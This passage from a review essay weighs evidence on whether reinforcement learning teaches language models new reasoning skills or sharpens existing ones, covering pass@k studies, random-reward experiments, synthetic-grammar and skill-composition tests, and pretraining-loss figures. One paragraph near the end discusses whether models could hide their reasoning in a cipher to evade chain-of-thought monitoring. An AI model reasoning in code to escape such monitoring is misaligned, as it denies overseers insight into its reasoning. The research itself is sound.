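To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the 12 of 30 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which is further support because a program is very unlikely to pass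 a full set of tests by luck.

Solutions can be hard to judge, even by hand. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model eventually sets up a valid equation, but it adds the four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

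In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases distort the whole comparison. They define CoT-pass@k, which uses the pass@k formula but counts in $c$ only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution three times.

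They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' results, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more reliable, because those problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected.

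The base model sometimes reached correct answers by luck, despite faulty reasoning. In one solution, it wrongly concluded that a rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other, but still reached the correct answer, 480. In another, it set up a volume calculation with wrong entries, never carried it out, and stated the correct answer, 104. It may have guessed that answer or remembered it from a published solution.

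However, the trained model's advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model found correct solutions within a few attempts, and it disappeared on Minerva. The judge may also have favoured the trained model. The judge's instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it could fail a short solution with a valid idea but pass a longer version of the same solution. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand, but we can't tell from those checks how often the judge penalised brevity.

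They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups of answers, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.5 and flawed reasoning about −0.4. But a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets the same large reward as a sound one. In the researchers' own training run, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, yet a substantial share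 of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

If Wen and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning makes sound reasoning more common on problems that the base model mostly solves by luck. This would be a real improvement that pass@k does not measure. It could still be amplification, since the base model can reason soundly on easier problems.

### Tasks the starting model never solved

Supporters of the acquisition view often cite ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for unusually long and on a wide range of tasks. They reported that the starting model never solved some tasks, even with the most attempts they tested, while the trained model always solved them. They argue that earlier studies found no such gains because those studies stopped training too soon and trained mostly on mathematics.

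Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight developers, retested ProRL with up to 16,384 attempts per question on logic puzzles, games and other tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

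On three tasks, though, ProRL stayed ahead through the largest number of attempts tested: pattern puzzles on a single row of cells, a planning task called boxnet, and another version of graph colouring. Of the 48 questions that only the second version of ProRL solved, 39 were outside mathematics. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' explanation, although the same model could no longer solve 113 questions outside mathematics that its starting model could.

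Some of these comparisons mean little at such large values of $k$. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, but guessing numbers at random would solve nearly all of them in that many attempts.

ProRL also started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from R1's solutions. The experiment therefore tests what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not a base model.

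A task that the starting model never solves may not require a new mechanism. Suppose that colouring a graph takes 20 choices and the starting model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the whole task about once in a million attempts, so if it tries 16,384 times, every attempt will almost always fail. If training raises the success rate of each choice to 95%, the model will solve the task 36% of the time. It would then pass this test for a new capability, even though training only made it more reliable at choices it could already make.

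### A curriculum with help from a teacher

The largest reported increase in pass@256 comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so in each of three rounds they sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, then continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

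Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because it didn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B initially couldn't solve 61 of the training problems, and after three rounds it could solve 21 of those. Over the same rounds, the teacher supplied complete solutions to 40 problems that the model couldn't solve at the time. These solutions alone could account for the improvement on the training set. They couldn't directly account for the gains on new problems, but a few dozen examples can have a large effect if they elicit something the model already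 knows.

Some starting scores are also implausibly low. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt and 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same reasoning model to judge AIME solutions. A limit on answer length or a mismatch in answer format could produce such scores, and training that fixed either one would raise pass@256 without making the model better at mathematics.

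Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, and the same explanation could apply. The single-attempt results are also inconsistent. The main results list 63.9% on MATH-500 for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B, but the appendix lists 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

### When random rewards work

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, it might help even when the rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or favoured wrong answers. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

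A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. For this model and benchmark, the result is some of the clearest evidence that training can produce large gains by amplifying abilities the model already had.

Random rewards are as likely to make an answer more probable as less. Shao and colleagues propose that these effects don't cancel out because GRPO caps the size of each change, which is called clipping. Suppose the cap is 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so the cap never limits its rise. But the cap does limit its fall, by removing the downward push once the probability drops below 72%. Random updates would therefore tend to favour what the model is already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work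 well on these problems.

The gains didn't carry over to other model families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Strengthening the approach a model already tends to use won't help if that approach isn't a good one.

Contamination may also explain the difference. According to the same review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

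*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model's outputs less varied. It argues that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

Neither contamination nor the quality of the answers can explain everything, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, showed with newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected, task-focused data. The second had seen only 5 billion more tokens, on top of about 3.9 trillion. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on both sets, with identical random rewards:

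| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Before mid-training | After it began | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| After mid-training began | Before mid-training | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| After mid-training began | After it began | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

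The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must lie in the model. The best runs are less impressive than they look, because the average gains were small and choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers. Still, a jump from 13.5% to 80.0% is far too large to be noise in the test.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, but never exceeded 23% without it. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so training must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematics questions.

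These results affect how much to rely on studies of Qwen models, which include many of the experiments on weights, features and steering. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can get nearly three quarters of the usual gain without any information about correctness. An accurate study of what changed inside such a model may therefore describe mostly a change of style, and its findings may not apply to Llama or to problems that Qwen finds hard. A model trained with random rewards would be a useful control, because any internal change that also appears in that model isn't specific to learning from correct answers.

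### What a success in a thousand attempts means

Training that only fixes answer format can produce the usual pattern of a large gain at pass@1 and none at large $k$. Suppose a base model always finds the right answer but only 5% of the time writes it in the format the grader requires. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training that fixes the format raises pass@1 to 100% and leaves pass@256 almost unchanged. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, to avoid helping them with the reasoning, but the examples would also have helped with format.

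The choice of prompt can matter as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

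Contamination has the opposite effect at large $k$. A base model trained on a problem may occasionally reproduce its memorized answer, which makes the model look more capable than it is and can make reinforcement learning look as if it added nothing.

Solving a problem once in a thousand attempts is also much less useful than solving it reliably. With k = 1,024, pass@k counts a problem as solved if just one answer is correct, even if nobody could pick that answer out from the other 1,023 without the answer key. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may have a sound method that it rarely uses or a method that usually fails partway through, or it may have guessed correctly by luck.

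Researchers can't distinguish these cases using pass@k, although improving in each case would require different changes inside the model. They need tasks where they know what the base model has learned, guessing almost never works, and the answers can't have appeared in the pretraining data.

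## Controlled tests of whether reinforcement learning combines skills into new ones

Nobody can search all of a large model's training data, so a skill that seems missing from a base model may only be rare. Some researchers therefore build small artificial worlds, such as an invented grammar or a set of text functions with meaningless names. A model knows little about such a world beyond what they teach it, so they can withhold a skill and be fairly sure the model lacks it. If the skill appears during reinforcement learning, they can check which of its parts the model already had.

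In these controlled tests, reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model learned separately, but it often fails. Comparing the failures with the successes shows the conditions under which it works.

### A grammar with checkable steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an invented grammar of 20 letters. Each letter has one, two or three possible expansions into longer strings. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. No two letters share an expansion, so each expansion has exactly one reverse step, called a contraction.

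They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, one rule at a time. These chains had no goal. Reinforcement learning then supplied one. The researchers took a single letter, expanded it several times, and trained the model to reduce the result to that letter. For ndiq, the target is a, and a solution by the rules takes three steps:

$$\text{ndiq} \to \text{qiq} \to \text{qs} \to \text{a}$$

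Because the researchers knew every rule, they could sort each contraction the model wrote into one of four kinds. The examples here use the three rules above:

| Kind of step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | nd → q |
| Macro | Applies several rules in sequence, without writing the steps between | nds → a |
| Parallel | Applies rules to separate parts of the string at once | ndiq → qs |
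| Spurious | Matches no combination of rules | ndi → a |

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. The reward required only a properly formatted chain ending in the right letter, so the model could also have earned it with spurious steps.

The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens so that the model would need shortcuts. Level 1 problems can be solved within this limit using only primitive steps. At level 2, the shortest solution made of primitive steps is one step too long, and each higher level adds another step. The researchers used levels 1 to 3 for reinforcement learning and tested the model on problems up to level 5.

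The researchers gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The zeros are partly due to the 256-token limit. A model that takes only primitive steps can't finish a level 4 problem within that limit, however well it knows the rules, and the pretrained model might have solved some with more tokens. The result therefore shows only that this model almost never wrote the necessary shortcuts, not that it was incapable of solving the problems.

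The shortcuts took a long time to appear. Early in reinforcement learning, successful solutions consisted mainly of primitive steps. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive steps at about iteration 12,500, and parallel steps followed. By the end, the model had built up a stock of macros that it reused, and most of the macros in its solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

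In the model's output, a macro is clearly a recombination, because it joins known contractions into a step that pretraining never contained. Inside the network, the model might get from nds to a without writing qs by performing both contractions in successive layers, or it might have stored "nds → a" as an additional rule, which would be new content in an old mechanism. Abdulsalam and colleagues audited what the model wrote but did not trace its circuits, so both explanations remain possible.

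### Why imitation copies bad shortcuts

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers, discards the wrong ones and learns to imitate the rest. Both methods used the same problems and sampled four answers to each. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. Rejection fine-tuning also produced macros, but far more of its steps were spurious than GRPO's.

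A short calculation suggests why. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ sampled answers succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out the cap on updates and the KL penalty, GRPO makes that step more or less common according to the sign of

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The fraction of successes containing the step minus the fraction of failures containing it is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}$, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes and trains the model to copy each one in full, including the spurious step.

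GRPO doesn't check whether a step is valid, either. If a spurious step regularly led to the right letter, GRPO would make it more common, so the method filters out bad shortcuts only if they tend to fail. The researchers also show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would change the model in the same direction. They differ because they learn from a few answers at a time over many updates, which fits their late divergence.

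### Shortcuts in a pretrained model

A given macro in the grammar always consists of the same letters, so the model could have memorised it. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify Boolean circuits. These circuits combine true-or-false inputs through logic gates.

The experiment represented the gates with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model could already solve 39 of 40 circuits that fit within this budget, but it rarely solved harder ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. A solution counted only if every step was valid, and every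 success used at least one macro.

The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so the model had to apply each shortcut to text it hadn't seen. In the table, ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
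| $X \land (Y \oplus \lnot Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \land Y) \lor X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so it can be dropped. The model extended this idea to the third shortcut, which it had never needed in training. It never used the fourth shortcut, which relies on a different idea.

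Qwen seems to have generalised modestly from the shortcuts it had practised, although the unpractised cases involve only 20 circuits. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may only have connected the disguised gates to rules Qwen already knew, since it had very likely seen Boolean algebra during pretraining. But the fourth shortcut is a standard textbook rule, so if Qwen had mainly been recalling such rules, it should have used that one at least occasionally.

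### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for the acquisition view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, such as one that removes repeated letters, and gave them names like "func_16". They used rejection fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another, without showing it the definitions. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning, so the model couldn't have memorised the pairs.

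Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on problems with three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90% but left it near zero on problems with three or more. With rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, accuracy on three functions never exceeded 2.6%. As in the grammar, learning from failures seems to have mattered.

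On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. In pass@k tests, the base model usually catches up as attempts increase, as it did here on the easier problems with one or two functions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they tested problems that the base models could already solve.

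The model's mistakes also changed. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the nesting more than half the time and worked out only one function. After training on pairs, it no longer did this, and 55% of its answers contained a mistake in carrying out an individual function.

This change suggests another explanation, that reinforcement learning may have partly undone a habit from the first stage. That stage used about 116,000 examples, each with a single function, and may have taught the model to treat every problem that way. Abdulsalam and colleagues also object that Llama's pretraining may already have supported composition, which makes it hard to tell whether the model learned to compose or amplified an ability it already had.

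Yuan and colleagues tested whether the learned skill transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. In a model that had already learned the basic skills of both text functions and Countdown, reinforcement learning that included nested text functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%, although it included no Countdown puzzles. Training on single text functions raised accuracy only to about 20%. A model that had practised nesting but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught a general habit of working through every part of a problem, which helps only if the model can already do the parts.

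### When separate practice fails

In other experiments, practising skills separately did little to help models combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often raised models' accuracy on those skills above 69%, but almost all the models failed on problems that required two skills together. The training excluded all such problems, so the models never received a reward for combining the skills.

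He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks involving data structures, which are ways for programs to organise information. One copy was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations. The copy trained on single operations improved on those but hardly at all on sequences that mixed insertion and deletion. The copy trained on sequences improved on sequences and did about as well as the other copy on single operations.

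The gap was largest when the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. Both copies performed almost perfectly on single operations. On whole problems, the accuracy of the copy that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer. The other copy did much better, but its accuracy also dropped steeply.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

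$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on the practised single operations. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all situations, between the number of times a situation arises in a whole problem and its share of the practice examples. If a problem has 20 steps and practice covered exactly the same mix of situations, $C$ is 20, so a 1% error rate allows up to 20% failures. If switching from insertion to deletion accounts for a tenth of those steps but only a thousandth of the practice examples, $C$ is at least 2,000, and the bound guarantees nothing at that error rate. The bound explains why good single operations don't ensure good sequences, but not why the models failed.

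Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where even reinforcement learning on combined problems didn't help. They used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic in a small number system with scrambled symbols, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with three to five linked parts, where later parts use earlier answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy substantially if the supervised data had included some two-part problems, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

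They point out that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. But the two training runs started at different levels of difficulty. Yuan's model was trained on pairs, which it sometimes got right at the start, whereas the unseeded arithmetic model started on problems with at least three parts and may never have produced a correct answer for reinforcement learning to reward.

### Which combinations are hardest

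The difficulty of a combination depends on more than the number of parts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They replaced the numbers in each solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 became the pattern A/B + C.

The researchers removed that pattern and all its four-number extensions from the training set, and the model still learned to use them correctly. The base model could already write all of these patterns, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning invented them. But even with 512 times the training budget, the base model very rarely wrote them on puzzles that needed them, and reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to use them.

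Patterns with the same number of steps also differed in difficulty. For four-number solutions whose final operation was a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another, 77% when it divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. In the hardest case, such as A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to the division before it writes the complicated part. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning acquired the patterns in a different order, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone.

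### More reliable steps

A model may also gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at individual steps, without learning anything about how to combine them. As in the earlier example of colouring a graph, these improvements multiply over a long solution if errors are independent. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the overall success rate to about 60%, roughly a hundredfold increase.

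Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They created four unfamiliar systems of algebra, used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. After training, accuracy on whole problems was closely related to the product of the accuracies on their steps.

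Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they define capability by which problems a model can solve. Inside the network, it looks like amplification because the model performs the same operations in the same order, only more reliably. The two descriptions are compatible. Much of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities arises when people use one definition to dispute claims based on the other.

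The experiment has some weaknesses. Even on single operations, rewards started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps, so the models may have been learning the unfamiliar notation or the answer format, which would also have made longer problems solvable. Llama and Gemma also became worse at some operations they had mastered, which is one way a trained model can start failing problems that its base model could solve.

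Errors aren't always independent. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pairs of functions, it solved 64% of the two-function problems, as it would if it got each function right 80% of the time. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the three-function problems, but it solved only 27%. Longer combinations seem to cause additional errors, perhaps because the text becomes longer and stranger at each step.

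The improvement from single-step practice also seems to contradict the poor results of such practice with nested functions and data structures. A likely reason for the difference is that the algebra problems repeated one operation in sequence, which instruction-tuned models can already work through. Their weakness was in the individual operations, whereas Yuan's starting model often ignored the nesting, which better execution of each function can't fix.

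### The first correct combination

Qu's experiments with two operations on strings of digits provide the clearest test of whether a model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can help. Besides the models that had never seen the operations combined, Qu trained versions on 100 or 300 combined examples before applying the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The Qwen3-1.7B versions in the table could all perform each operation almost perfectly by itself:

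| Combined examples seen before reinforcement learning | Solved before, 1 attempt | Solved before, 64 attempts | Solved after, 1 attempt | Solved after, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

With 100 examples, reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts, as the acquisition view predicts. With 300, most of the gain was in single-attempt accuracy, as the elicitation view predicts. The model, task and algorithm were the same in both cases, so whether a study finds expansion or amplification can depend on how much the model could do at the start.

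*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar dependence with four chained text functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. It reached about 40% after supervised practice on combinations, and about 50% after subsequent reinforcement learning.

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs two conditions to combine skills into new ones. The training problems have to reward the combination, which they didn't in *OMEGA* or in the single-skill runs with functions and data structures. The model also has to get the combination right occasionally, which Qu's Qwen model without combined examples never did in testing. Training on pairs of functions and on the grammar met both conditions.

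The model also has to learn the component skills before reinforcement learning can combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) measured how many attempts starting models needed to catch up with their versions trained by reinforcement learning. The starting model caught up by 32 attempts when supervised training hadn't taught the component skills well enough, but was still clearly behind at 512 when it had.

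This requirement is less strict than the title suggests, because a model can have skills that a test of the parts misses, as some of Qu's models did. After 300 combined examples, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of three of these models from less than 1% to between 17% and 40%.

### What earlier training has to supply

These models depend heavily on their starting point, including what their pretraining data contains. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions appeared in the grammar model's pretraining data. Models that had seen few contractions never reliably developed macros or parallel steps.

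To test whether the number of contractions was what mattered, the researchers trained another model on data with as many contractions as a more successful model had seen, but with fewer of them in a row. This model developed about as few shortcuts as one that had seen fewer contractions. Seeing each rule many times wasn't enough without examples of one contraction following another, which reinforcement learning could later compress into a macro. This is good evidence that the shortcuts grew out of sequences in the pretraining data, even though the data didn't contain the shortcuts themselves.

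The arithmetic experiments in *Select and Improve* show the same dependence for whole strategies. A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits calculating a result, or backwards from the result, which suits finding an unknown starting number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models one strategy and others both, then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems:

| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After |
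|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model taught both strategies chose between them at random at first, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem. The other models never learned the strategy they hadn't been taught. The backwards-only model became almost perfect at finding unknown starting numbers but stayed at about 12% on calculating results.

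The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When reinforcement learning used only problems of the same length as the supervised examples, both single-strategy models became slightly worse on longer ones. The score of the model that knew both strategies more than doubled, mainly because it learned to choose the right one and partly because it became better at using them. Both changes are amplification, so a model can improve this much without learning a new method.

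Zhao and colleagues, in *Echo Chamber* (2025), varied the pretraining data. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Zhao's team found that when a model had seen answers in several formats, reinforcement learning made it settle on one of them, and not always the best one. The arithmetic model, by contrast, kept both strategies and used each where it worked. One possible reason is that the arithmetic problems came in two types that favoured different strategies.

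Qu also describes experiments in which Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning helped most with tasks near the edge of what the model could already do. Using part of a fixed amount of computation for mid-training also made the model better at handling new problems later. Gandhi and colleagues found that models that seldom checked their work, backtracked or set intermediate goals improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining on text rich in these habits largely removed this difference. The chess model likewise depended on earlier supervised training.

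Guo and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that worked on power sampling) reported that models struggle to reason in ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. A model that can reason in English and convert text into a cipher has both skills the task requires, but it has to use them together at every word. Having both skills evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them fluently. The finding is mildly reassuring for people who monitor a model's written reasoning for safety, because a model is less likely to hide its reasoning in a code it can barely reason in. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model for a long time to reason in such a code.

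### From small worlds to real problems

Artificial worlds make combining skills look easier than it is in practice because their steps are clearly separated and a program can check the result exactly. In a mathematical proof, a model may have to work out what the steps are. Artificial worlds also make combining skills look harder. A large training set usually contains problems of many difficulties, so a model can learn to combine two skills before it faces a problem that needs five, and it is less likely than Qu's models to get stuck at zero.

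Some results do carry over. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary training problems so that the answer to the first became a quantity in the second. The table compares reinforcement learning on these pairs with reinforcement learning on the original problems, using test problems made of three parts:

| Model size | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
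| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models also improved on standard tests. This supports the finding that practising combinations helps with longer ones, in models much larger than those in most of the artificial worlds. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to combine skills for the first time, because nobody controlled their pretraining data. In a small test on calling software tools, He and colleagues found the same advantage for practising combinations.

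The lookahead bottleneck may also affect formal proofs. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checkable proofs. They classified proofs that split into two parts by which part required more work. The second part required more work in 35% of the proofs in the model's supervised training data, compared with 29% of the proofs the final model wrote for the same problems. Reinforcement learning may have made the model avoid proofs that require planning ahead. However, the supervised version of the model wasn't available, so the researchers compared the final model's proofs with its training data and can't be sure that reinforcement learning caused the shift.

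Training time may be the hardest part of the grammar experiment to relate to large language models. Iterations in a small grammar don't correspond to training steps in a large model, but the order of events could still be similar. If researchers had stopped the grammar experiment at iteration 4,000, they would have seen a model that applied its old rules better but wrote few macros, and they would probably have concluded that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing skills. Many studies of circuits and features in language models follow runs of a few hundred steps, so they could miss changes that appear only after the basic skills have become reliable.

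## What is known about the largest and deployed models

The longest reinforcement learning runs take place inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mechanism that forms slowly is most likely to appear in their models. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't release matching base and post-trained versions of their leading models. The progress measurements they do publish suggest that much of the improvement in 2024 and 2025 came after pretraining. Their interpretability researchers have also published a few findings, which show that many features survive post-training, but these mostly concern a model's character rather than the skills that improved.

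### How much of the improvement came after pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40.5%. Because the measurement uses the base model, post-training can't affect it.

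In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both published these losses for their companies' models, Pachocki in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan's article also compares them with Anthropic's index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of that article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

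| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

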